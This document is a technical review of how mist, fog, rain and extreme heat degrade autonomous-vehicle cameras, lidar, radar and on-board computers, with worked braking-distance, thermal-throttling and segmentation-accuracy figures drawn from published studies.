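In 50 m visibility, an object 40 m away keeps 9% of its contrast, since t = exp(−0.06 × 40) = 0.09. Suppose a camera records brightness from 0 to 255, and in clear air a pedestrian's coat measures 40 and the road behind it 90. If the mist measures 200, the coat becomes about 185 and the road 190. The difference shrinks from 50 levels to fewer than 5, which may be little more than the camera's noise. Software can stretch the contrast, but it stretches the noise by the same factor. In *STEREOFOG*, Pollak and Menon (2023) trained a defogging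 model on real image pairs, and it did worse as the fog got denser.

Bijelic and colleagues used three boards that reflect 5%, 50% and 90% of the light to measure how fog reduces image contrast. As the fog thickened, the white board became darker in the image, the black board became brighter and the grey one stayed about the same. The loss of contrast was similar for small and large droplets, within measurement error.

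At night, much of the airlight comes from the car's own headlights lighting up the droplets in front of the camera, so high beams can make the view worse.

### Echoes from lidar and radar

In uniform mist, the strength of a lidar echo from an object at distance R is

P = C·β·exp(−2·a·R)/R²

where β is the object's reflectivity and C covers the energy of the pulse and the quality of the receiver. This is a shortened form of the equation in Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020), in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* For the object 40 m away in 50 m visibility, the exponential is exp(−4.8), or 0.8%. The mist removes more than 99% of the energy that would have come back in clear air.

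In patchy mist, a·R is replaced by the total extinction along the beam, so one dense bank can weaken the pulse more than all the thinner mist around it. Ten metres of mist with a visibility of 12.5 m weakens the pulse as much as 40 m of mist with a visibility of 50 m.

A stronger laser helps little in mist. By the formula, a lidar that can just detect a car at 200 m in clear air reaches about 31 m when visibility is 50 m. Doubling the pulse energy would add 83 m to its range in clear air but only about 4 m in the mist. Eye-safety rules also limit the pulse energy.

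The droplets also send some of the pulse back and, as with rain, those a few metres away return the most light. The receiver records a broad early hump from the mist, then a small peak from the object. Most lidars keep only the strongest one to three peaks from each pulse and report each as a point. If the hump is stronger than the object's peak, a lidar that keeps one point reports a false obstacle a few metres ahead and discards the real object. Panwar and colleagues use the same rule in their simulated lidar.

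Radar avoids both problems because its waves are 4 mm long and fog droplets are far smaller, at 1 to 40 micrometres according to Panwar and colleagues. An object much smaller than the wavelength scatters energy in proportion to the sixth power of its radius. If a raindrop of 1 mm radius split into a million droplets of 10 micrometres, the droplets together would scatter roughly a millionth as much as the drop did. Fog droplets still absorb a little of the radar's energy, about 2% for the object 40 m away, based on textbook values for water.

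### The fog chamber at Clermont-Ferrand

Much of the evidence on real sensors comes from a fog chamber that Cerema, a French public research body, runs at Clermont-Ferrand. It is 30 m long, 5.5 m wide and 2 m high. Nozzles fill it with fine droplets, which gradually evaporate. In one run, visibility rose from 10 m to more than 300 m in about ten minutes. An instrument measures visibility every second, so researchers can match each sensor reading to a known density of fog.

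In *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019) tested two lidars from Velodyne and two from Ibeo, all operating at 905 nm. They moved a 90% reflective board along the chamber and recorded the last distance at which each lidar detected it. When visibility was below 40 m, that distance was well under 25 m. The echo formula gives about 22 m for a lidar rated to 120 m, as the Velodyne models are, so weakening of the beam alone could explain the limit.

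Three of the four lidars had ranges within half a metre of one another, and the fourth, an older Velodyne, did worse. Droplet size mattered only in the thickest fog, at visibilities around 13 m, where all four did worse in radiation fog, which has smaller droplets. The target board got wet during the tests, and because it always faced the sensor, the water probably strengthened the echo, so the ranges are best cases.

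Bijelic and colleagues also tried more laser power, a variable noise threshold and the use of several echoes, which together added a few metres of range. On automatic settings, the lidars ran at an average power level of only 5 out of 7. The team suspects that the strong echo from nearby fog made the control software reduce the power, when distant targets needed more.

A white board is easier for lidar to detect than a black one. Li, Duthon and colleagues measured how clear fog had to be for each beam of a Velodyne UltraPuck, a lidar with a rated range of 200 m, to give the correct distance. For one point on a black board 15 m away, visibility had to reach 77 m. In thicker fog the lidar reported much shorter distances, which grew towards 15 m as the air cleared. Traffic signs, which have a coating that reflects light straight back to its source, were fully detectable at the same distance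 in 15 m visibility.

The team then fitted a statistical model to the measurements. The table shows the lowest visibility at which it predicts a correct reading.

| Distance to the object | Very dark surface | Best reflective sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 80 m | 10 m |
| 15 m | 99 m | 11 m |
| 20 m | 103 m | 12 m |
| 25 m | 135 m | 14 m |

The figures for dark surfaces are rough, as the model's average error was about 6 m at distances of 10 to 15 m and 22 m at 20 to 25 m. Still, the difference between the columns is large enough to matter on a road. In 50 m visibility, this lidar might detect the number plate of a car 25 m ahead but miss the tyres and windows of one 10 m ahead. The lower half of a dummy pedestrian reflected about as little light as the black board, and it barely appeared at 15 m in 40 m visibility.

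The standard camera in Bijelic and colleagues' chamber test had a similar problem with unlit objects. With headlights on and a visibility of 30 to 40 m, it showed only reflective objects, such as a construction sign. A gated camera also showed the dummy pedestrians at the far end of the chamber, about 25 m away.

A gated camera sends out a flash of near-infrared laser light and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. In this test the shutter opened 90 billionths of a second after the flash, enough time for light to travel 13.5 m out and 13.5 m back. Light reflected by nearer droplets arrived before the shutter opened. Each image combined 2,000 such exposures.

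The gated camera's advantage grew when the team added an oncoming car with its high beams on. In 50 to 60 m visibility, the glare removed the contrast between the test boards in the standard camera's image beyond about 15 m. The gated camera's image hardly changed, because its exposures were very short and a filter blocked nearly all light except the laser's wavelength.

But gating doesn't restore the light that mist removes on the way to the object and back, so a gated camera also has a limited range. The chamber was too short to measure that limit. *LIBRE* (2020) tested lidars in a weather chamber with 200 m of fog, which would be long enough. Researchers still regard gating as useful, and *PhysDNet* (2026), a system for removing fog from images, combines gated images with lidar distances.

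### What newer sensors have changed

The largest reported gain for lidar comes from keeping the whole returning signal instead of a few peaks. In *Lidar Waveforms are Worth 40x128x33 Words*, Scheuble, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to interpret the signals of neighbouring beams together. In fog, it recovered at least half of the points on weakly reflecting targets out to 57 m, compared with 29 m for conventional peak detection and 40 m for the best rival method. Even in clear air, conventional processing reached only 43 m.

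That is a big improvement, but little evidence from real fog supports it. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, count only 13 real foggy frames in the earlier study. They recorded 7,527 frames of their own in a car park, using a fog machine to put dense patches of fog between the lidar and cars 10 to 20 m away.

Measurements by Ikeda and colleagues show how much conventional lidars discard. In the densest fog, where the cars' echoes lost more than 60% of their strength, the car was among the three strongest peaks for only 35% of the beams that should have hit it, and was the strongest for 12%. In moderate fog the echoes lost 30% to 60% of their strength, but the car was the strongest peak for only 26% of beams. An echo can be strong enough to detect and still be weaker than the echo from the fog in front of it. Ikeda and colleagues have not yet reported how many of these hidden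 cars can be recovered by software, and their data contain no natural fog.

Changing the wavelengths a camera records has helped less. In *Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation in harsh weather conditions?*, Mehra, Riffard and colleagues (2025) tested two short-wave infrared cameras, which record wavelengths up to 1.7 micrometres, in the Clermont-Ferrand chamber. In 87 foggy images of one person and one car, a standard detector found 110 of the 174 objects with one infrared camera, 101 with the other and 103 with an ordinary camera. A second detector found 120 with one of the infrared cameras but also produced 111 false detections.

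Infrared seems unlikely to bring a large gain. The infrared cameras kept working at somewhat lower visibility, even though the detectors were at a disadvantage with infrared because they had learned from visible-light images. But Bijelic and colleagues cite a laboratory finding that fog with a visibility below 500 m weakens all wavelengths from 0.6 to 1.5 micrometres about equally. For the same reason, a 1550 nm lidar probably has little advantage in mist beyond its stronger pulse.

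Thermal cameras work at 8 to 14 micrometres, much longer wavelengths than visible light, and headlights cause no glare in their images. The survey *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) cites tests in which fog affected them much less than it affected near-infrared cameras. Caltrans, California's transport department, reports that thermal cameras reliably detected obstacles in dense fog during field trials for snowploughs and tow trucks. But *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) notes that mist lowers the contrast of thermal images because droplets absorb part of the radiation.

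Thermal cameras probably help more in mist with smaller droplets. Droplets 2 micrometres across are much smaller than the wavelengths these cameras detect, so they scatter very little thermal radiation. Droplets 20 micrometres across are larger than those wavelengths and can block about as much thermal radiation as visible light. A thermal camera that works well in valley fog may therefore do much worse in cloud on a mountain pass.

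### From visibility to a safe speed

A car can avoid a stationary obstacle by braking only if it detects the obstacle from farther away than its stopping distance, which is

s = v·T + v²/(2·B)

where v is the speed, T the reaction time and B the braking deceleration. Suppose the system reacts in 0.5 seconds and the car brakes at 4 m/s², a more cautious figure for a wet mountain road than the 5 m/s² used earlier. At 60 km/h, it travels 8.3 m before the brakes engage and 34.7 m while braking, or 43 m in total.

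On an 8% descent, gravity cancels about 0.8 m/s² of the braking. The braking distance grows to about 43 m and the total stopping distance to about 52 m. A car that detects an obstacle 50 m ahead stops in time on a level road but hits it at a little over 10 km/h on the descent.

Even this is optimistic, because sensors may not detect every object 50 m away when visibility is 50 m. An unlit object at that distance keeps only 5% of its contrast. If the sensors detected the obstacle only at 25 m, the same car on the descent would hit it at about 47 km/h. Bijelic and colleagues likewise concluded that the ranges they measured were too short for an emergency stop. The table gives the highest speed from which the car can stop in time.

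| Detection distance | Level road | 8% descent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 65 km/h | 59 km/h |
| 25 m | 44 km/h | 40 km/h |
| 15 m | 33 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 10 m | 26 km/h | 24 km/h |

On a single-track road, two cars approaching each other must both stop within the distance between them. If they detect each other at 50 m, each has about 25 m to stop, although their lamps may give earlier warning.

In patchy mist, the safe speed can drop faster than the car can comfortably slow down. A car that enters a bank of mist at 60 km/h and brakes gently, at 2 m/s², travels about 39 m before it slows to 40 km/h. If it can detect obstacles only 25 m ahead in the mist, it is moving too fast throughout those 39 m to stop within that distance, so it has to start slowing before it reaches the mist.

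## What does extreme heat do to the sensors and the on-board computer?

The main risk from extreme heat is that it can slow the on-board computer. Chips automatically slow down when they reach their temperature limit, so the software may detect a pedestrian late even when the cameras have a clear view. Heat also adds noise to camera images and can hide people from thermal cameras. Researchers have measured these sensor effects in laboratories, from drones and with fixed cameras, but have published very little from cars driven in hot weather.

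### Noise in camera images

An image sensor counts the electrons that light releases in each pixel. Heat releases electrons too, and their number varies at random, so software can't subtract them exactly. *Stagioni* (Kodukula, Katrawala and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds of noise that grow with temperature: noise from this "dark current" and "read noise" from the sensor's circuits.

The variance of read noise is proportional to absolute temperature, so warming the sensor from 25 to 85 °C increases the noise by only about 10%. Dark current grows much faster. By a common rule of thumb, it doubles with every 7 °C rise, which makes it nearly 400 times as strong at 85 °C as at 25 °C.

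Heat degrades images of dark scenes more than images of bright ones. Suppose a pixel collects 10 dark electrons per second at 25 °C, and each exposure lasts 10 milliseconds. At 85 °C, the pixel collects about 38 dark electrons per exposure. In daylight, when light releases thousands of electrons, another 38 make almost no difference. In a dark scene where light releases only 20, they raise the random variation from about 4.5 electrons to 7.6, which makes a faint object much harder to distinguish. At 60 °C, a more likely sensor temperature on a warm night, the variation is only 4.8. The worst case is probably a car entering a dark tunnel or underground car park on a very hot afternoon.

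Kodukula and colleagues focused mainly on cameras with a processor stacked directly under the sensor. They modelled a phone-type sensor with no heat sink and checked the model against a real one. The model's thermal resistances imply that each watt of processing warms the sensor by nearly 30 °C, so a 1 W processor would bring it to about 75 °C in 45 °C air. Stopping a 2.5 W processor cooled the simulated sensor by 13 °C within 20 milliseconds, so such a camera could briefly pause processing to take a cleaner image. Many car cameras instead send their images to a central computer, which keeps most of that heat away from the sensor.

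### Lidar drift and temperature ratings

A lidar's distance readings shift slightly as it warms up. In *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2017) pointed a 16-beam lidar at a white wall 1.45 m away and ran it for an hour from a starting temperature of 27 °C. The measured distance fell by just over 5 mm in the first 15 minutes, then rose until the 41st minute. They suspect that heat slightly deformed a mirror, but they could not read the lidar's internal temperature. *LIBRE* used a warm-up of at least 30 minutes before measuring, but 30 minutes would have been slightly too short for this lidar to settle.

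An error of 5 mm is harmless for braking and well within the manufacturer's stated accuracy of ±2 cm. The test also took place in an ordinary room, where the heat came from the lidar itself. In a hot climate, the sensor's rated maximum of 60 °C is a bigger concern. Air at 50 °C leaves a margin of only 10 °C even before the sun warms the housing. Sunlight of 1,000 W/m² delivers about 9 W to the lidar's top surface, in addition to the 9 W that the lidar consumes.

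Car makers usually ask for chips with a wider temperature range. AEC-Q100, a set of qualification tests from the Automotive Electronics Council, has four grades that all start at −40 °C. The upper limit is 85 °C for Grade 3, 105 °C for Grade 2, 125 °C for Grade 1 and 150 °C for Grade 0. A grade shows that a chip works and survives within its range, but the tests don't measure how well a complete camera detects pedestrians at the top of that range.

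Shah, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspectral Sensors and Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 216 commercial cameras of a newer type, which divides light into more colour bands than an ordinary camera does, and found none that met even Grade 3, the lowest grade. Those with silicon sensors typically work from −20 to 70 °C. Sensors made of indium gallium arsenide, the usual material for short-wave infrared cameras, tolerate a narrower range and typically need active cooling.

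### Hot air over the road

Air just above sunlit asphalt can be 20 °C hotter than air at head height. Hot air bends light slightly less than cooler air, so light that meets the hot layer at a very shallow angle curves back upwards. A camera then records a patch of sky on the road, which looks like a puddle. Rising air also makes distant objects wobble and blur.

Both effects are probably minor at the distances that matter for braking. If the air is at 45 °C and the layer touching the road is at 65 °C, light curves back up only if it approaches the road at an angle of less than about 0.3 degrees. For a windscreen camera 1.4 m above a level road, the false puddle therefore starts roughly 250 m away. A car travelling at 120 km/h needs about 130 m to stop, even at the moderate 5 m/s² used in the first braking example. For a bumper camera 0.5 m above the road, the false puddle starts about 90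 m away. Textbook formulas for turbulence suggest that the wobble shifts an object 200 m away by less than one pixel in many car cameras. These are calculations, and measurements from a car on a hot road could differ.

### When the background is as warm as a person

Thermal cameras, which may help in some kinds of fog, have a particular weakness in heat because they rely on a person being warmer or cooler than the background. Skin is usually at about 33 to 35 °C. Early on a summer morning the road is cooler than that, and a person appears bright against it. By early afternoon the asphalt may be at 60 °C, and the same person appears dark. In between, and again as the road cools in the evening, the road and skin temperatures match and the person almost disappears from the image, which researchers call thermal crossover.

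Most of the evidence comes from drones. *WiSARD* (2023), a collection of visible-light and thermal images for wilderness rescue, includes a coastal scene with people on warm rocks. A model trained on visible-light images detected a person there with high confidence, while one trained on thermal images missed everyone. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) reports that software counting people in thermal drone footage found only 7 of 25 on one evening flight, and it lists hot rocks as a source of error.

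Crossover can happen in cool weather too, because sunlight warms dark surfaces well above the air temperature. *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods* (2022) describes a drone flight over a Virginia highway at noon, when the air was at 13 °C. The thermal-only models did badly at finding vehicles, which the paper attributes to low resolution and the warm asphalt. At ground level, *Cascaded information enhancement and cross-modal attention feature fusion for multispectral pedestrian detection* (2023) notes the same problem with pedestrians in daytime thermal images.

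When people go from brighter than their background to darker in a thermal image, the detector faces a domain shift that more training can correct. Training can't help when people match the background exactly, because the image then contains nothing to learn from. *Seasons in Drift* (Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues, 2021) studied seasonal shifts with a fixed thermal camera on the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. A person detector trained on February images had a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.79 in January, 0.49 in April and 0.48 in August. Extreme heat can't explain the drop, since the air averaged only 4.5 °C in April and 17 °C in August. Adding training images from one week in March raised the August score to 0.61. Each month's test used only 100 images, all from one place, but the result suggests that a thermal detector trained in one season may need retraining for another.

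### Why a hot chip slows down

Almost all the electrical power a chip uses turns into heat. If the chip gets too hot, control software lowers its clock speed so that it uses less power. This is called thermal throttling, and it slows every calculation. Peluso, a researcher at the Politecnico di Torino, puts the critical temperature at around 90 °C for most commercial boards.

A simple model predicts when this will happen by treating the chip as a single object, or "node", with one temperature. If the power stays constant, the chip settles at

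T_end = T_air + R·P

where P is the power in watts and R the thermal resistance, the number of degrees by which each watt warms the chip. A good heat sink or fan lowers R. Starting from a temperature T_start, the chip reaches after t seconds

T = T_end + (T_start − T_end)·exp(−t/τ)

where τ is the time constant, which is longer for a heavier chip and heat sink.

Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat*, apply this model to a small computer in a sealed, sunlit enclosure on a robot. They assume R = 2.0 °C/W, τ = 30 seconds, 5 W when idle and 25 W at full load. In 45 °C air, the idle chip is at 45 + 2 × 5 = 55 °C. At full load, its temperature rises toward 45 + 2 × 25 = 95 °C and passes the 90 °C limit after 30·ln(40/5) = 62 seconds. Throttling then cuts the power to 15 W until the chip has cooled to 85 °C. The table applies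 the same formulas to other temperatures.

| Air temperature | Temperature the chip heads for at 25 W | Time from idle to 90 °C | Time throttled before it cools to 85 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 90 °C | never quite reaches it | – |
| 45 °C | 95 °C | 62 s | 12 s |
| 50 °C | 100 °C | 42 s | 21 s |
| 55 °C | 105 °C | 29 s | never quite cools to it |

A five-degree difference can therefore determine whether a computer never throttles or throttles repeatedly. The relevant temperature is that of the air around the computer. If a parked car's boot has heated up to 60 °C, the same chip reaches its limit after 21 seconds.

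More powerful computers need much better cooling. To stay below 90 °C in 45 °C air, a 25 W chip needs a thermal resistance under 1.8 °C/W, but a 500 W computer needs one under 0.09 °C/W, so manufacturers may use liquid cooling. NVIDIA's *Step into the future of industrial grade edge AI* describes a 75 W module rated up to 85 °C at the metal plate that carries its heat away. Even with that rating, the car maker has to provide a heat sink that warms up by no more than about 0.5 °C per watt in 45 °C air.

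### Can software avoid throttling?

A driving system could switch to a smaller, less accurate detector before the chip overheats. Roy and colleagues tested this in simulation with seven recordings: an off-road drive, a rough stretch of the same drive, rain, snow, fog, night, and video from a fisheye camera with a dirty lens. They looped each recording to fill a two-minute run, with 20 random variations of the processing delays and sensor noise. For every image, a rule chose one of four versions of the YOLO11 detector, and the power used by that version heated the simulated chip.

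When the computer always ran the largest detector, the longest period without an on-time detection averaged 12.5 seconds at 45 °C and 91 seconds at 55 °C. The one-node model explains both figures. At 45 °C, the gap is about as long as one period of throttling. At 55 °C, the chip overheats after 29 seconds and never cools enough for throttling to end, so the gap lasts for the remaining 91 seconds of the run and would have been longer in a longer run.

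The forecasting rule uses the formula above to predict the chip's temperature five seconds ahead, and rejects any detector that would heat the chip to 88 °C. The table compares this rule with simpler ones. "Agreement" measures how closely the detections match those of the largest detector.

| Rule | Late results at 45 / 55 °C | Time throttled at 45 / 55 °C | Agreement at 45 / 55 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
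| Always the largest detector | 60% / 88% | 20% / 76% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| React to delays only | 44% / 32% | 12% / 36% | 0.98 / 0.93 |
| Thermostat set to 88 °C | 41% / 29% | 0% / 0% | 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Forecast the temperature | 40% / 25% | 0% / 0% | 0.95 / 0.88 |
| Always the smallest detector | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.70 / 0.70 |

Forecasting prevented throttling in every run, but it lowered agreement. It had little advantage over a thermostat tuned to a known chip and air temperature. A thermostat gave the same balance of speed and agreement when set between 86 and 87 °C in 45 °C air, or at 85 °C in 55 °C air.

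Forecasting was more useful when conditions changed. A fixed limit on the use of the largest detector, tuned for 45 °C, left the chip throttled for 16% of the time at 50 °C and 31% at 55 °C. On a chip with 20% more thermal resistance, the 88 °C thermostat allowed throttling for up to 29% of the time at 55 °C. This chip is still warming by 0.9 °C per second at 88 °C, so switching slightly late lets it reach the throttling temperature. The forecasting rule avoided throttling there too, but Roy and colleagues had given it the new chip's heating parameters without retuning the thermostat.

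The late results in the table are due more to the deadline than to heat. Roy and colleagues set the deadline at the largest detector's median processing time, so that detector is late for half the images even on a cool chip. Rules that use it less often have fewer late results, which is why three of the rules appear to do better at 55 °C than at 45 °C. With 25% more time, the rule that only reacts to delays was late for 0.5% of images at 45 °C and 1% at 55 °C. It also delivered more accurate on-time results than forecasting on six of the seven recordings. A car maker that leaves some spare processing time may therefore lose little to throttling, if the software can switch to a smaller detector.

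Roy and colleagues chose the chip's parameters themselves, and those parameters represent a harsh enclosure. When they measured an Apple laptop running the largest detector, the one-node model fitted its heating to within 1 °C, with R = 2.8 °C/W and τ = 20 seconds. But the laptop's fans kept it from throttling, so the slowdown remains an assumption. The agreement score is also a weak measure of safety because it counts the largest detector's output as correct, so a smaller detector's score doesn't fall when both miss the same pedestrian.

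The simulation also discards late results, whereas a car could still act on them. If throttling lengthens processing from 250 to 500 milliseconds, a car at 60 km/h travels another 4.2 m before it brakes. This delay could cause a collision, but it is very different from the car seeing nothing for 91 seconds.

### Tests on real boards

*Impact of Thermal Throttling on Long-Term Visual Inference* (Benoit-Cattin, Velasco-Montero and Fernández-Berni, 2020) measured throttling on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap general-purpose computer. In one indoor test without a fan, the computer reached its 80 °C limit after about 50 seconds, and its speed eventually fell from 16 to 10 images per second. A fan prevented throttling in every software combination tested, but it had to run 33% to 65% of the time.

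They then put the board outdoors in a black cardboard box without a fan. As the air in the box warmed from 22 to 36 °C, the board lost 19% to 28% of its speed, depending on the model it was running. These temperatures are mild for a desert afternoon, but a car's computer should also be cooled much better than a bare board in a box.

Whether the computer throttles depends on its workload as well as the weather. Roy and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which Krišlauks, Tiscenko and others ran a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful module, in an outdoor enclosure at 40 °C. The module throttled under an artificial stress test, with its processors at 96 and 99 °C. It did not throttle when running YOLOv8, an ordinary object detector, which used about half as much power.

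Heat also makes a chip use more power, which the simple model leaves out. Ahmadi, Abdelhafez and colleagues (*Hot Under the Hood*, 2023) ran seven image-recognition models on an older Jetson board in a temperature chamber. The board used about 20% more power on average at 70 °C than at 25 °C, partly because transistors leak more current when hot. Processing times changed by up to 5%, even though the board never throttled. If Roy and colleagues' chip behaved the same way and used 25 W in 25 °C air, its temperature would rise towards about 100 °C in 45 °C air, instead of 95 °C.

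Some products throttle as part of normal operation. Luxonis' *Operating temperature*, a guide to the company's smart cameras, gives an air limit of 50 °C for one model. Its chip reaches about 95 °C under sustained load, and software slows it down to keep it from getting hotter. The guide warns that this can mean fewer images per second or longer delays. A camera rated for 50 °C may therefore not run at full speed at that temperature.

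A slower chip may also expose software faults. In *GPU Temperature Simulation-Based Testing for In-Vehicle Deep Learning Frameworks*, Zou, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested the software that runs neural networks in Apollo and Autoware, two widely used driving systems. They simulated a graphics chip in air from −40 to 50 °C and changed its speed to match. They found 21 faults, including 18 crashes, and linked 11 of the 21 to temperature. Developers have confirmed 15 of the faults. However, the team altered the networks to provoke faults, so the count is a poor guide to how often the software would crash on a hot day. The paper also attributes some rounding errors to a slower clock, which is doubtful because a slower clock gives a circuit more time to finish each calculation.

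### What companies say about their heat tests

Companies that run driverless cars in hot places test for heat but publish few numbers. Waymo's *Beating the Heat* describes tests of Chrysler Pacifica minivans in 2017. Engineers had been testing them for almost a year, starting in a wind tunnel that can reproduce the highest temperatures recorded in the United States. They then drove the minivans on steep desert roads near Davis Dam, in traffic on the Las Vegas Strip and in Death Valley. Slow traffic and long climbs are useful tests because the car produces a lot of heat while little air flows past to cool it. The vehicles recorded more than 200 measurements per second, and Waymo concluded that the hardware was ready for extreme heat. It did not publish the measurements or the air temperature during the drives.

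Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, tested its seventh-generation car in Turpan, a desert city in Xinjiang. According to China Daily's *Pony.ai's seventh-generation Robotaxi secures high-temperature operating permit* (2025), the driving system worked in air above 42 °C and endured up to 47 °C, with sunlight of up to 1,300 W/m² and the air conditioning off. The sunlight figure is surprisingly high, since clear midday sun is usually nearer 1,000 W/m² at the ground and about 1,360 W/m² at the top of the atmosphere. It may be a brief peak or include reflected light. Turning the air conditioning off makes the test harder if the computer relies on cabin air for cooling. The article gives no chip temperatures, processing delays or detection ranges, and despite its headline it names no authority that issued a permit.

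WeRide runs driverless taxis in Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Xinhua Silk Road's *Autonomous Driving Technology Paves Way for Smart Mobility in the UAE* (2026) reports that air temperatures there are often above 40 °C from April to October and surfaces get close to 70 °C, conditions in which ordinary sensors and computers can fail. It says WeRide and local engineers adapted the cars to run continuously in the heat, but doesn't explain how they cooled the equipment or how much performance the cars lose on the hottest days.

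## How much accuracy do vision models lose on real roads in rain and mist?

A vision model trained only on clear-weather images can lose about half its score in rain or fog, but further training on bad-weather images recovers most of the loss. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) tested HRNet, a network that labels every pixel of an image. HRNet scored an mIoU of 0.80 on Cityscapes, a standard set of clear daytime street images, mostly from Germany. On Swiss roads it scored 0.45 in rain and 0.38 in fog. After training on Swiss bad-weather images, it scored 0.78 in rain and 0.75 in fog.

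These figures don't cover monsoon bursts. They also overstate the effect of weather, because the country and the camera changed too.

### Matched images and sorted recordings

No one can photograph a street in clear and bad weather at the same moment, so Sakaridis and colleagues drove each route twice, once in fog, rain, snow or darkness and once on a clear day. They used GPS to pair each image taken in those conditions with a clear-day image from almost the same spot.

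Pairing each bad-weather image with a clear one makes the labels more reliable. An annotator first labels only what is unmistakable in the bad-weather image, then uses the clear image and the original video to fill in the rest. A building hidden by fog can therefore still be labelled correctly, and a model that misses it gets a lower score. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image. The dataset has 4,006 labelled bad-weather images, about 1,000 for each condition.

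Even matched images differ in more than weather. Traffic changed between the two drives, and the camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it on clear days and at night. The scores above also compare Swiss bad-weather images with Cityscapes rather than with their matched images.

Many other datasets consist of separate recordings sorted by weather. This is easier, but the rainy drives may have taken place on busier or darker roads than the sunny ones. *RADIATE* (2020), a collection of radar recordings, shows how misleading the results can be. A vehicle detector's average precision was 0.79 in sunshine and 0.42 under overcast skies. Clouds overhead have practically no effect on a car's radar, so differences in traffic or location probably explain most of that gap. The same detector scored 0.48 in fog and 0.34 in rain, but those differences could have affected these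 scores too, so neither is good evidence of how weather affects accuracy.

Even within ACDC, whether fog or rain looks harder depends on which images are used. *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its networks scored about 0.77 in fog and 0.70 in rain on ACDC's validation images, but 0.74 in fog and 0.79 in rain on its test images. The validation set has only 100 images for each of these conditions, against 500 in the test set, so a gap of a few hundredths between two kinds of weather means little.

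Careful sampling can remove some of this confusion. *MUSES*, another driving dataset, spreads its 2,500 labelled images evenly across combinations of time of day, visibility and precipitation, so a low score in rain is less likely to result from rainy images being darker. The traffic may still differ between rainy and dry images.

### What Swiss rain and fog cost

The table gives the ACDC scores of three networks, first after training on Cityscapes alone and then after training on ACDC.

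| Network | Training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet | Cityscapes | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| HRNet | ACDC | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| DeepLabv3+ | ACDC | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| DeepLabv2 | Cityscapes | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DeepLabv2 | ACDC | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

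HRNet lost 0.45 between Cityscapes and ACDC, and training on ACDC recovered 0.40 of that. Most of the loss therefore came from domain shift, which training can correct, and only a small part could have come from information missing from the images. The older DeepLabv2 scored 0.65 on Cityscapes, according to the supplement by Sakaridis and colleagues, so it lost 0.27, and training on ACDC recovered 0.17 of that.

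A model that did well in clear weather did not necessarily do well in bad weather. HRNet was well ahead of DeepLabv2 on Cityscapes, a clear-weather dataset, but slightly behind it on ACDC until it was trained on bad-weather images. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that HRNet had overfitted to Cityscapes. When they trained it on both datasets together, it scored 0.75 on ACDC and 0.81 on Cityscapes, with no loss of accuracy in clear weather.

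Models have more trouble recognising people in fog than the averages suggest. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained and tested DeepLabv3+ on one condition at a time, its IoU for pedestrians was 0.54 in fog, 0.71 in rain and 0.78 in snow. Its IoU for the road surface was at least 0.92 in all three. Distant people cover few pixels, and fog removes much of their contrast.

The top scores on ACDC have risen only slightly since 2021, but models now need far less bad-weather training to reach them. Leta and colleagues list 0.78 as the highest score for networks trained on ACDC's labels. HyperAI's *Domain Adaptation On Cityscapes To Acdc*, a leaderboard for models that learn without those labels, lists the methods SoMA at 0.79 and Rein at 0.78. In 2021, the best network trained only on Cityscapes scored 0.44.

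ACDC contains no rain at night because each recording includes only one adverse condition. This is a significant omission, since monsoon bursts often come late in the day. Even without rain, night was the hardest condition for all three networks after training on ACDC.

### Bad weather on Indian roads

The closest equivalent for India is *IDD-AW* (Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues, 2023), a dataset recorded in cities, villages and hilly areas. It has 5,000 labelled scenes: 1,500 in rain, 1,500 in fog, 1,000 in low light and 1,000 in snow. A prism inside the camera splits the light between two sensors, so every colour image has a matching near-infrared image from the same moment and viewpoint. The dataset has no matching clear-weather images of these scenes.

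Shaik and colleagues also introduced a stricter score, Safe mIoU, because ordinary mIoU treats all confusions alike. Mistaking a truck for a bus hardly affects how a car should drive, but mistaking a motorcycle for pavement could be fatal. The dataset arranges its 30 labels in a tree with four levels, and a mistake costs more if the two labels are far apart in the tree. For a class that matters to safety,

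Safe IoU = IoU − Σ (d/n)·m

where the sum covers all the wrong labels. For each one, m is the number of the object's pixels that received it, divided by the same total area as in ordinary IoU. The distance d is half the number of steps between the two labels in the tree, and n is the number of levels, here 4.

Suppose a motorcycle covers 100 pixels. The model labels 80 of them correctly and 20 as pavement, and labels nothing else as a motorcycle. The ordinary IoU is 80/100 = 0.80. The distance between motorcycle and pavement is 3, so the Safe IoU is 0.80 − (3/4)·0.20 = 0.65. If the object were a truck and the model labelled the 20 wrong pixels as a bus, the distance would be 1 and the Safe IoU would be 0.75. If the model labelled the whole motorcycle as pavement, the Safe IoU would be −0.75.

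Safe mIoU is only a rough measure of danger. It uses the same distance between classes whether a model mistakes a motorcycle for pavement or pavement for a motorcycle, although missing a motorcycle and braking for a false one are different risks. The score also doesn't account for how far away an object is or whether it is in the car's path.

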